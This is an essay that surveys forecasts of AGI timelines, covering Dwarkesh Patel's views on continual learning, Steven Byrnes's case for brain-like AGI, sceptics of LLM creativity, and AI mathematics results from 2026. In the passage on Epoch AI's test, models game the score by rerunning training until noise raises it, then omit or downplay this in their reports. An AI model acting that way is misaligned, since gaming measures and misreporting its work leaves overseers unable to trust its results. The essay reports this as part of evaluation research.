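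Patel based much of this on the more than 100 hours he had spent trying to get models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays for his podcast. He rated them five out of ten. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraph and showed it the result, its next suggestions were better, but by the end of the session it had lost what it had learned about his taste.

To show why written notes were not enough, Patel imagined a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next student. No student would learn to play. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, can teach real skills, but someone has to build practice tasks and a way to score them for each small part of a job. Patel's human editors, by contrast, had improved by noticing what worked.

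Patel thought that if AI progress stopped completely, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even then AI would automate white-collar work within five years, because companies could easily collect data on each job.

Patel gave even odds that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, by 2028. He gave the same odds that it would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person by 2032. He thought AI would take longer to master using a computer than programming because there was less data to learn from and a model might work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. He also thought the yearly chance of AGI would fall sharply after 2030, when companies would no longer be able to increase training compute fourfold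 every year.

Patel expected a sudden jump in AI's value once it could learn like a person. Copies of an AI could do different jobs and pool what they learned, so the AI would in effect learn every job at once. He thought this might produce a superintelligence even without better algorithms.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him about the importance of continual learning, while Amodei was more hopeful that a solution was near.

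### Early replies

Kokotajlo agreed with most of the essay. His only serious disagreement was about when AI would be able to learn on the job, which he put at the end of 2028. He expected AI to speed up AI research, so he thought an innovation that seemed due in 2032 would arrive years earlier. Until then, he thought companies could get by with clumsy methods, such as retraining a model on workplace data every week and later every day.

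Another commenter thought people and models differed only in degree, since people also learn by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. AI was worse at judging its own work and learned less from each example, but it was improving at both. This commenter also questioned whether learning was the main obstacle in most jobs, since models at the time failed at software tasks that took a person only three hours, too little time for on-the-job experience to explain the gap.

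In the same reply, the commenter roughly estimated that a human lifetime of thinking takes perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations, and that AI companies would soon use 10^27 to train a single model, or about 3,000 lifetimes' worth. An AI that learned as much as a person does from each example and each operation would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once. The commenter thought AI would probably automate AI research before it learned that efficiently.

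### Why companies teach one skill at a time

In December 2025 Patel added an argument based on AI companies' spending. They were paying for thousands of practice environments to teach models to use web browsers or build financial spreadsheets. Patel argued that this would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job, and that AGI was not close if they couldn't.

A biologist Patel met at a dinner described having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because laboratories prepare slides differently and it isn't worth building a training program for one small task in one laboratory. Most jobs include many such tasks, and they change from day to day.

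The example is more convincing than the argument about spending. A company that expected a human-like learner in three years could still profit from selling a model that used spreadsheets well today, and put the revenue toward research. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes leading companies still buying thousands of these environments in November 2026, from an industry worth about $10 billion. By then Patel himself expected superintelligence by 2030.

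He also considered whether automated AI researchers without this ability could invent it. He found this "super implausible", because they would have to solve a problem that people had worked on without success for most of a century, while lacking the basic learning abilities of a child. He thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

### Possible training methods

By June 2026 Patel was more optimistic about finding a way for AI to learn on the job. One candidate was on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, a model has all its experience of the job in its context. A copy without that context then attempts a similar problem, and training moves its prediction of each token towards the original's prediction. Nobody has to score the result, and the copy learns what helps with the work rather than memorising the whole transcript.

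A more speculative candidate was "dreaming", in which a model builds a simulation of its workplace and practises in it. If each had two hours to learn an Atari game, the game-playing program EfficientZero would probably beat a human novice, because it plays dozens of imagined games for every step of the real one. An office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

Patel suggested that by the end of 2027, a model might work with someone for a week and then, if that person approved, update its weights with what it had learned. But in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel still held that models could not do whole jobs if they could only leave themselves notes.

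The researchers he interviewed in September had found problems with these methods. According to 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?", meaning recursive self-improvement), Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten said that models start to lose older, general abilities after hundreds of small updates, whether through self-distillation or ordinary training on examples. Reinforcement learning changes the weights very little, so it does less damage but also adds little new knowledge. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, added that a model eventually stops improving if a company keeps training it, so companies end up training a new one.

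The group expected the time between new models to shrink from months to weeks, then days and eventually hours. Hourly retraining might be enough for many employers, but it would have to preserve the model's old skills and learn from one workplace's small amount of data.

### The November 2026 reversal

Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* on 13 November that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

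Patel's new argument began with mathematics, where AI had recently solved hundreds of important problems by being extremely persistent and connecting ideas from different fields. Ord and others saw little sign that it could ask profound new questions, but Patel argued that this weakness would matter less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, and most individual problems matter to them mainly because they might lead to new theories. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model smarter. An AI that could only work through well-defined problems would therefore be more valuable to these companies than to mathematicians.

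The transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, is one example. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because researchers had already identified its central mechanism, attention, as a way to train in parallel and pass information across long texts. A persistent search through combinations of known ideas might have found it sooner. But this is easier to see in hindsight, since many other combinations must have looked just as promising in 2015, and testing them would have cost money.

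Patel also cited signs that AI was already speeding up research, including METR's assessment of Anthropic and the growing use of coding agents at OpenAI. The 10% of OpenAI researchers who used the agents most went from about $1,000 worth of use a day at the start of summer 2026 to over $7,000 by the end of August.

He expected that once AI could do this research, it would make as much progress in a single year as there had been between GPT-3 and GPT-6. The resulting systems would be general in the way people are, including being able to learn on the job.

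Patel kept most of his 2025 argument. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel 2026), published on 24 November, he said that current models were worse than people at almost everything and that their poor learning still limited their usefulness. GPT-6 could solve a famous mathematical problem but couldn't be his video editor. He did drop the claim that an AI without human-like learning could not invent such learning. Without that claim, the 2025 argument still explains why people keep most jobs now, but is much less useful for predicting how long they will keep them.

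This brought him close to Kokotajlo's reply of June 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, wrote that many people who revised their forecasts that month seemed to be making up for not having changed their minds sooner. But Patel had some new evidence, because the results in mathematics showed that AI could make important discoveries without learning as people do, though not that it could discover a new way of learning.

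The progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 made models better at nearly everything but, by his own account, did not enable them to learn on the job. Another six years' worth of similar progress might not do so either, however quickly it came. His forecast therefore depends on AI researchers finding a new kind of method as well as working faster.

### Whether success in AI research can be checked

Cindy Wu argued in a reply to Patel on X that he had skipped the hardest part. Before an AI can improve a score, someone has to define one that rises only when models really get better. This is difficult because measures tend to become less reliable once people try to maximise them, which is known as Goodhart's law. Wu thought most of the work of building AGI lay in turning vague goals into measures that AI could not game.

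Patel first answered that good measures already exist. For pretraining, researchers can test how well a model predicts text it has not seen. They could also measure how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or test whether an AI trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity.

The prediction test, Patel's clearest measure, works well for comparing model designs, but Patel's own research shows that it is unsuitable for comparing training data, which contributed more to the gains in efficiency. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Because the training data varied, they could not fairly compare the models by how well they predicted one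 fixed set of text, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks, which made the results noisier.

Performance on unfamiliar video games is also an imperfect guide to how well AI can do a job. The best models did well on the games in ARC-AGI-3, but Patel still considered these models worse than people at most jobs.

Patel also argued that better data mostly comes from machine-learning researchers, who filter text and generate artificial examples without being experts in the subject matter. That fits his findings on pretraining but fits later training less well, because the companies that build practice environments hire experts in fields such as finance to design the tasks and decide what counts as success. AI agents can speed this up, but it still requires someone who knows what good work in the field looks like.

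His strongest answer was that learning methods tend to be general. Researchers developed the transformer to improve translation, but it also worked for images and many other kinds of data. Companies first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, then found them useful elsewhere. A narrow measure can therefore be enough to find a broadly useful method, if researchers test the method on other tasks afterwards.

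A test by Epoch AI shows how this can go wrong. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither model had seen. The paper's technique was a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Each AI had 3,000 hours of chip time. Adjusted for slower training, the more successful AI achieved only 15% of the paper's improvement, apparently by copying older methods.

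Both models also gamed the measure by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. The records of their reasoning show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its report, and Sol left them out of its own. Newer models had probably seen the paper in training but still fell short of its results.

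The test covered only one paper, and models had improved a great deal over the previous year. The cheating was also fairly easy to correct, because researchers can rerun the final method and average the results. AI research can still be checked much less cleanly than mathematics, because reruns take computing power and staff time, and formal proofs don't have random variation.

Learning on the job may be among the hardest abilities to measure. In June 2026 Patel argued that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that thousands of copies of an AI can attempt it from the same starting point. He used this to explain why AI had improved more slowly at using websites than at coding. A coding project is easy to copy, but Amazon would block a thousand bots testing its checkout. Six months in a real job is even harder to repeat, so researchers would have to rely on shorter simulations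 and hope the results carried over.

O'Neill adds to this doubt by distinguishing two kinds of research. Some projects have a clear number to improve, while others require someone to choose a new goal. Alec Radford of OpenAI chose a new goal when he began training models to predict the next word in large amounts of text, rather than trying to improve a score from DeepMind's work on games. People could still choose such goals while AI did the experiments, which would speed up research without automating all of it. Schulman thought the last part of the work left to people would be deciding what they want from AI, but he also thought AI might surpass top experts at all computer-based mental work within three or four years. O'Neill was more worried that further progress would need a fundamentally new technology that existing AI could not help invent.

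## Steven Byrnes's case that AGI will come from brain-like methods

O'Neill worries that further progress might need a fundamentally new technology, and Steven Byrnes has argued something similar for years. Byrnes, a physicist by training, is a research fellow at Astera, a foundation in California. He thinks language models will never become AGI, however much companies improve them. He instead expects what he calls "brain-like AGI", software that learns and makes decisions by the same principles as the human brain. He studies it as a danger to prepare for, and hopes the people trying to build it keep failing.

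Byrnes sets a high bar for AGI. His example in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) is an AI that writes a business plan, founds a company and brings its revenue to $1 billion a year with no human help. He cares less about what an AI already knows than about whether it can work out what it doesn't know. Someone who has never run a restaurant can learn by running one. In Byrnes's experience, people who expect language models to become AGI instead describe projects such as collecting thousands of restaurant owners' emails as training data or building a simulated restaurant for the AI to practise in. He thinks an AGI wouldn't need such a project.

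### A learning system and a steering system

The 15-part series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (Byrnes, 2022) divides the brain into two systems. The learning system, which includes the cortex, starts out nearly blank and gains knowledge and skills from experience. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate, evolved reflexes and drives, such as hunger and the urge to care for one's children.

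Together they do roughly the following:

1. The learning system builds a model of the world by predicting what will happen next and correcting its mistakes.
2. It uses the model to imagine a plan and the likely results.
3. Part of the brain estimates how good those results would be, and the person acts if the estimate is high enough.
4. The steering system responds to what actually happens, for example with pleasure when a hungry person eats, and the learning system adjusts its estimates and habits.

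Engineers call this actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning. The "actor" chooses what to do, and the "critic" judges how well that choice is likely to turn out. Without the steering system, there would be no reason to choose one action over another. Byrnes points out that if MuZero, a game-playing program of this general type, always received a reward of zero, it would act at random forever.

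The human cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Byrnes thinks this uniformity suggests that one general learning method handles everything from vision to mathematics. Nobody knows what the method is, and there are dozens of competing theories about what the layers do. But he thinks engineers could copy the method without understanding the whole brain. In *"Intro to brain-like-AGI safety" series just finished* (Byrnes, 2022), he compared the task to knowing how to train an image-recognition network, which is much easier than understanding everything inside a trained one.

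One reader who had modelled the basal ganglia thought the cortex did much the same kind of thing as a language model. On that view, AI mostly lacks equivalents of the other parts of the brain, and AGI might be a language model with a few additions. Byrnes doubts this because AI researchers already know about most of what those parts do and use it where it helps. The two views lead to very different forecasts, since additions to a language model could arrive much sooner than a replacement.

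### How much language models owe to imitation

Byrnes has never published a complete case against language models, but his essays contain most of one:

1. Language models get most of their abilities by imitating human text.
2. Imitation can't reproduce the learning through which people build new bodies of knowledge over years.
3. People built language, science and a world economy with no teacher, so some learning method can do this.
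4. AGI will therefore need a different method from the one behind language models.

The obvious objection to the claim about imitation is that companies now also train models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for answers that a computer can check. Byrnes answered in July 2026 in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (Byrnes, 2026). Suppose a model that produces random text has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of solving some problem. Imitation raises the chance to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it from there to 90%. Byrnes measured each contribution in bits, or the number of times the chance doubles:

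imitation: log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 322 bits

reinforcement learning: log₂(0.9 / 10⁻³) ≈ 10 bits

He made up these numbers, but they resemble a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues. If a model trained with reinforcement learning could solve a problem, the same model without that training could usually solve it too, given perhaps 1,000 tries. Byrnes warned that this study and similar ones used older, weaker models. But another paper reported that longer reinforcement learning let models solve problems that the original models never solved.

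Byrnes suspected that those problems just had many steps. If a solution takes 20 correct steps in a row and a model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts. Raising its accuracy to 95% per step lets it succeed 36% of the time, even though it could already get each step right some of the time. The count in bits is also a poor measure of usefulness, since this improvement turns a useless model into a valuable one. Byrnes agrees that reinforcement learning matters a great deal in practice.

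A reader asked why companies would spend a fifth of their training compute on reinforcement learning if it contributed so little. Byrnes replied that it makes a small change to the model, but one that companies badly want and can't get more cheaply. He also revised a heading that had said reinforcement learning contributed less to models' capabilities, so that it now says reinforcement learning conveys less information per hour of chip time. The new claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open how much reinforcement learning can eventually improve a model.

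A language model would provide strong evidence against Byrnes's view if it used checkable rewards to master a subject far from anything people had thought about. AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, used such rewards to surpass centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in 72-hour training runs. As of July 2026, Byrnes had seen nothing comparable from language models.

Byrnes did not count AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 as evidence against his view. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) reports that in May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. Byrnes wrote that mathematicians with the right background could quickly fit the solution into what they already knew, much as one learns a stranger's name, whereas learning a new field takes years. He was less sure about the Jacobian conjecture, which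 a Claude model settled in July, because he believed nobody outside Anthropic had seen the model's reasoning. Someone who had examined that result told Fortune (2026) that people could check it, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

### Learning that builds on itself

Patel wanted AI that could learn a job over several months. Byrnes uses "continual learning" to mean something broader, in which each new idea makes further ideas possible, with no obvious limit. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026), he borrowed Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and imagined sealing the data centre for 100 years. If the geniuses were like people, whoever opened it would find new sciences and schools of philosophy. He doesn't think language models would produce either, even with unlimited space for notes.

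Byrnes starts with a simpler case, in which a model is trained the way language models are, on a record of another program learning the video game Breakout over a million rounds of practice. The model could learn to predict the program's moves at any stage in that record. But its weights stay fixed once training ends, while the other program would go on changing its weights as it played. To keep predicting the program's moves, the model would have to work out the effect of millions of such changes without making any. He argues that the only practical way to find out the effect of those changes is to make them, and a system that does so is no longer imitating.

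He also proposed an experiment in which researchers would train a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then give it linear algebra textbooks to read and ask it to solve problems that go beyond them. Byrnes strongly predicts that it would fail. A student has to understand matrices before eigenvectors, and a model's fixed number of layers limits how many ideas it can build on top of one another for each token it writes. It then starts the next token with the same weights. Byrnes thinks the model would understand its own notes no better than it understood the textbooks, whereas a person's notes help because the person has changed while writing them.

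A critic replied that models can get around their fixed number of layers by writing. A model could work out a simple explanation of a matrix, write it down, then read it back and use it to understand the next idea. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations that work well for it. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain such explanations. The critic also doubted that automating AI research would require learning anything as deep as a new branch of mathematics, since the field already has most of the concepts it needs. This second objection seems more damaging, because if it is right, AI could transform AI research without passing Byrnes's test.

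Nobody has run the experiment. If the model succeeded, Byrnes would be wrong about what models can do with fixed weights. Failure would be weaker evidence, since companies are already looking for ways to update a model's weights after deployment. Byrnes believes these methods won't turn language models into the kind of learner he means, but he left the question out of the essay, which is now the biggest gap in his case.

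Byrnes's point about people having no teacher is much harder to dispute. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had not grown up with a grammatical language created a new sign language among themselves. One reader pointed to a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel in which groups of artificial agents, with no human language to copy, invented symbols with clear meanings. But those agents learned from rewards rather than text, so the experiment fits his view fairly well. A counterexample would be a group of language models that built a new field after a long period cut off from people.

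### Why the last step could be short

Byrnes believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. Like Erdil, he notes that the brain's design has to fit in a small genome, and like Yudkowsky, that only small changes separate people from chimpanzees. Yet people with the same brain design that served their ancestors on the African savannah later invented computers and rockets. He thinks AI companies make up for the missing core with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering.

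The table shows his estimates from June 2025. He offered most of them as guesses.

| Quantity | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Research needed to get from the first clearly impressive version to superintelligence | 0–30 person-years |
| Time this would take | 0–2 years |
| Hardware needed to train and run a human-level system | About one gaming graphics chip |
| Compute needed for training | A thousandth of what GPT-4 used, or about 2 × 10²² operations |
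| Training time with a more typical set-up, such as ten H100 chips | About two weeks |
| Wait until the new method arrives | Probably 5–25 years |

The training figures are roughly consistent. Ten H100s at full speed do about 10¹⁶ operations per second, so 2 × 10²² operations would take 2 × 10⁶ seconds, or 23 days. The research estimate of 30 person-years is much further from other people's. Fifteen people could do that much work in two years, whereas Byrnes says *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same stretch.

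Byrnes expects most of the difficulty to come before the new method can do anything that language models can't. A language model quickly acquires what people already know, then struggles to go beyond it. A brain-like system would have to work out nearly everything for itself, so it might look unimpressive for years. But if it could reach human level that way, he sees no reason for it to stop there. Its developers could give it more artificial neurons, run it faster or make copies that share what they learn. They could also draw on some 100,000 neuroscience papers, whose details would become much more useful once someone understood the overall design.

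Bostrom summed up the speed of takeoff in a rough formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = effort applied / difficulty of improving it

Byrnes thinks that after the breakthrough, a small team could reach superintelligence fairly easily, even without AI's help. Most other people who expect a sudden takeoff think AI will multiply research effort faster than the problems get harder. For Byrnes, self-improvement would only shorten an already short period. He also expects the developers to reach superintelligence before they release a product, because their engineers could get more from improving the system than from preparing a release, so there would be almost no economic warning.

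### Whether the first version would need a data centre

The most detailed reply to *Foom & Doom 1* came from a reader who expects a slower takeoff. This reader argued that the basic idea behind language models would fit in a 30-page guide, yet turning it into today's systems took years of research. The reader added that developers would combine an early brain-like system with language models, which would spread its effects over a longer period. Byrnes doubts that the combination would help. A person who hears a baffling remark asks what it means, and he thinks a built-in urge to repeat the remark would make it harder to understand.

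Byrnes and the critic disagreed most sharply about computing power. The critic estimated that a program like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times as much compute to become strongly superhuman at Go as it needs to match a skilled player. Multiplying Byrnes's 2 × 10²² operations by 300 gives 6 × 10²⁴, less than a third of what GPT-4 used, and any large AI company could pay for that at once. But the critic expected early versions to be about 1,000 times less efficient than a brain. If 2 × 10²² operations are enough for an efficient system, those versions would need as much compute as GPT-4 to reach human level and 6 × 10²⁷ operations to go well beyond it, which is several times the largest training runs that companies were planning in 2025. Companies would first have to find better algorithms or build more data centres, which would give the rest of the world time to notice.

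The prediction of a sudden takeoff therefore depends mainly on how efficient the first working version is. Byrnes based his estimate on his opinions about which computations the brain performs, and he didn't defend it in the essay. In a July 2026 addition, he argued that the long series of efficiency gains in language models came from features that brain-like AGI would not share, especially reliance on huge amounts of data and compute. This is a reason to expect fewer improvements after the breakthrough, but it doesn't show that the first version would be efficient.

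Another reader argued that evolution can build a complicated organ only through innovations that are each useful. If human intelligence depends on 20 such innovations, researchers might find a few of them, produce a mediocre AGI and need years to find the rest. Byrnes replied that a system with parts missing would probably not impress anyone, because it would do nothing that language models didn't already do better. Someone else compared this to copying a steam engine piece by piece. Engineers developed the real engine through many cruder ones that worked, but a copy might do nothing until the last piece was in place.

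### When it might arrive

Byrnes's range of 5–25 years, counted from June 2025, runs from 2030 to 2050. He gave no probabilities and added "who knows". He thought the earlier dates were possible because language models had gone from not existing to GPT-4 between 2018 and 2023, and because a method that needs few chips would not have to wait for data centres. He thought less than five years was unlikely because researchers still seemed so far from the answer.

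The record of brain-inspired AI is a reason to favour the later dates. By Byrnes's account, people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out the brain's methods, and their simulations of the cortex are toy models with no practical use. One reader saw no good reason to expect success in the next 5 or 10 years. The critic who had questioned the compute estimate disagreed, because a training run with as much computation as a human lifetime had recently become affordable, at about $200,000. Even so, this critic gave only about a 20% chance of AGI within a decade if progress with language models stalled.

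Another reader questioned whether AI researchers still have anything important to learn from the brain, quoting Millidge's view that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex" and noting that several alternatives to the transformer perform about equally well. Their similar performance could mean that scale matters more than design or, as someone replied, that all these designs share a limitation.

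Byrnes grants that valuable inventions rarely go undiscovered for long, but he cites exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that has resisted proof since 1859 despite a $1 million prize. He writes that some problems are just hard, and that the answer can still turn out to be elegant.

That example has since become awkward for him. In August 2026, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* described only an attempt by Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a complete proof found with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann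 Hypothesis* (2026). If language models can solve problems that defeated people for so long, they might also find the learning method that Byrnes is waiting for. Byrnes rejected this possibility in 2025. He expected language models to help researchers as search engines and programming libraries do, without adding much to the amount or quality of thinking devoted to the problem.

Others who agree with Byrnes about the limits of language models still expect short timelines. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) still holds that transformers will fall short of transformative AI, but expects them to speed up the search for a successor. It forecasts transformative AI in 2–10 years, with the earlier part of the range more likely. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026) argues that AI companies already have plenty of proposals for new methods but little reason to risk pursuing them while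 the current one keeps improving. If that improvement stopped, Alexander would expect a few months of confusion before one of the proposals worked.

A few months seems optimistic if Byrnes is right about how little anyone understands the cortex. But his comparison with search engines seems to understate AI's contribution, given how much of Anthropic's research AI already does. The best evidence for his view is Epoch AI's test, in which leading models fell far short of matching a recently published training technique. Nobody can say in advance what a new learning method should look like, whereas the Riemann hypothesis was a precise statement to prove. It is reasonable to move Byrnes's range somewhat earlier because of what language models did in 2026, but by much less than Patel moved his own forecast.

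### What Byrnes changed in 2026

Byrnes hardly changed his own forecast. In mid-2026 he again said 5–25 years, possibly more or less, which taken literally moves both ends of the range a year later. He still thought there was a kind of "figuring things out" that people can do over long periods and language models can't, "not now and not ever".

In June 2026, Byrnes said he regretted having used the word "plateau" in 2023 when writing about language models. He pointed out that each new version of the chess program Stockfish easily beats the one before, but none of them is going to take over the world. Language models might likewise keep improving at some things but always be bad at others that matter more.

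This fits the progress of 2026 better than a predicted plateau would, but it makes his view harder to test, because no benchmark improvement necessarily counts against it. Byrnes admitted that he found it tricky to predict from the supposed limitation what future models would be unable to do. He was confident only about extreme cases, such as inventing science and technology centuries beyond our own.

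His most testable claim is that language models will always be worse than people at the research needed to invent a new kind of AI. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a SAR in 2027 implies nearly the opposite. If language models become that good at research, Byrnes will have been wrong about them and probably about his timeline, but the AI they go on to invent could still be brain-like. He has said he doesn't much mind whether people or language models make the discovery, because he is mainly concerned with what happens afterwards.

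## Sceptics who doubted that language models could find new ideas

Several other alignment researchers shared Byrnes's doubts about language models but based them on what models had failed to produce rather than on a theory of the brain. They argued that a person who had read as much as a model should keep noticing connections that specialists had missed, yet in early 2025 models seemed to find almost none. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have long made similar criticisms, but they are not part of this circle.

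Much of the dispute depends on what counts as a new idea. Three achievements are easy to confuse:

- **Solving a stated problem:** someone has already written down the question, and AI answers it.
- **Joining known ideas:** AI notices that a method from one field settles a question in another.
- **Forming a new concept:** AI introduces an idea, such as probability, that lets people ask questions they couldn't have asked before.

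The same piece of work can involve all of them. Évariste Galois, for example, developed the concept of a mathematical group while working on the stated problem of which equations have a formula for their solutions.

### Wyeth's challenge

In February 2025 Cole Wyeth, who studies mathematical models of ideal agents, wrote that language models had "never done anything important". Wyeth said they had proved no theorem that anyone cared about and made no new connection in any science. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, turned this into a question on the forum LessWrong, *Have LLMs Generated Novel Insights?* Demski asked for examples of insights that had helped a scientific or mathematical project and did not seem to exist anywhere else. Wyeth predicted that there were none.

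Demski had heard a rumour about a chemist who couldn't get one step of a synthesis to work. A model explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a change that fixed it, and the chemist couldn't find the idea anywhere online. Demski hoped someone could confirm the story.

Readers suggested better-documented cases, but each had a weakness. DeepMind's FunSearch had found a record solution to a problem in combinatorics, but only after a model wrote millions of programs for an automated search. One of five hypotheses that a Google system gave a team of biologists matched their unpublished result, but the team had reportedly given the system a related paper of their own. In a paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez, models had proposed a conjecture and found a cleaner proof than the authors' own, but the authors had to pick that proof out from many wrong ones.

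One reader thought the sceptics were assigning credit unfairly. Mathematicians often find ideas by thinking of many half-formed ones and rejecting most of them. If a model suggests the half-formed ideas and a person does the rejecting, they have found the idea together. Anyone who gives the person all the credit until AI can do both will mistake steady progress for a sudden leap.

Wyeth answered that a proof of any open conjecture would count, unless someone had made up the conjecture for that purpose.

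### Ruthenis's bear case

Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025) made the most detailed forecast a month later. Ruthenis pictured a model's abilities as scattered points, each covering a problem solved in the training data and others very close to it. A model that can do one task often can't do a similar one, though a person usually could. When a model seemed insightful in open-ended conversation, Ruthenis suspected that the user was supplying the insight by choosing the most sensible reading of a vague answer.

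The essay made these predictions:

- Successive models up to GPT-6 would bring small conveniences and "meaningless benchmark jumps".
- Reinforcement learning would not help much outside subjects where answers are easy to check.
- Reports of AI making discoveries on its own would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked.
- By the 2030s models would be very useful tools, but would not have led to AGI.
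- Someone would find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, and by default everyone would die within a year.

Ruthenis thought few fundamental insights were missing and guessed that finding them would take 5–15 years. Ruthenis did not expect longer chains of reasoning to solve mathematics, but if they did, the other predictions might no longer hold. Even then, Ruthenis doubted that AI would produce new paradigms, because checking a proof is much easier than checking whether a new way of thinking is any good.

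### Benson-Tilsen and Demski on creativity

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen set a different standard, based on where a mind gets its ideas. An idea is "originary" if the thinker worked it out rather than copying it. It need not be new to the world, so calculus would qualify for someone who reinvented it independently. Children mostly learn what a chair is from their own experience, then attach the word to a concept they already have. Benson-Tilsen thinks language models do not learn this way.

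This matters because of what Benson-Tilsen means by AGI. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* defines it as something that affects the world in the way humanity does, by working out how to work things out. The argument for long timelines runs as follows:

1. General intelligence probably depends on several ideas about how to learn and think.
2. Evolution found them through an enormous search, and people have found few of them.
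3. Success at a growing list of known tasks is weak evidence that current systems contain the rest.
4. Forecasts should therefore remain spread over many years.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. When a model does something that once seemed to need general intelligence, people conclude that the model is more general than they expected. Benson-Tilsen says they should also conclude that the task needed less general intelligence than they thought. Training text also omits most of the process of discovery, because mathematicians publish tidy proofs and leave out their false starts.

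In their dialogue in July 2025, Demski gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2030. Benson-Tilsen gave less than a 4% chance that the leading companies' work would produce it by then. Demski admitted to being easily swayed on this question. Demski's median estimate was decades away after talking to Benson-Tilsen, but less than ten years away after talking to Kokotajlo.

Demski had noticed many of the same weaknesses. Models could explain category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, as well as a textbook, but made basic mistakes when Demski applied it to something slightly unusual. Their proofs of new theorems usually contained a logical error, and in newer models' proofs the error was only harder to find. Demski suspected that training had made models too eager to give the answer a user wanted, a problem developers could fix.

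Demski's main reply was that AI could achieve a great deal without creativity. The "deductive closure" of human knowledge is everything that follows from some combination of what people already know. A model that got close to it would outdo experts on a huge range of questions. It might go further by finding patterns in data. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities, and it could then identify the city as Paris. Benson-Tilsen objected that the model already had the concept of Paris and had only learned to attach a new label to it.

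They also disagreed about whether this would be enough to speed up the search for AGI. Demski thought AI could take over the routine parts of research, leaving people more time for creative work. Benson-Tilsen replied that most researchers never have the kind of idea needed, and lucky ones have one in a lifetime, so ten times as much free time would not produce ten times as many such ideas.

### The mathematics of 2026

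At the start of 2026, AI's results in mathematics were still fairly minor. In February, the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to solve ten research questions with AI. Mathematicians had chosen questions that were unlikely to be in the training data. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. The same month, Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) described how GPT-5.2 had proposed a new formula in particle physics and another OpenAI model had proved it.

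In 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt bet that AI would not write papers as good as the best of 2025 by 2030. By 2026 he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*. However, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May, Litt called the disproof "the unique interesting result produced autonomously by AI so far", as The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* reports. If he was right, Wyeth's complaint about theorems that nobody cared about had remained roughly true for 15 months.

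The results that autumn were far more important, and people played a different part in each.

Levent Alpöge guided the approach for much of his joint work with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". It is hard to tell from outside who supplied the decisive ideas. The proof that Alpöge released on 20 November was 17 million lines of Lean, a proof-checking language. A 76,000-line version followed five days later, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein checked and confirmed both.

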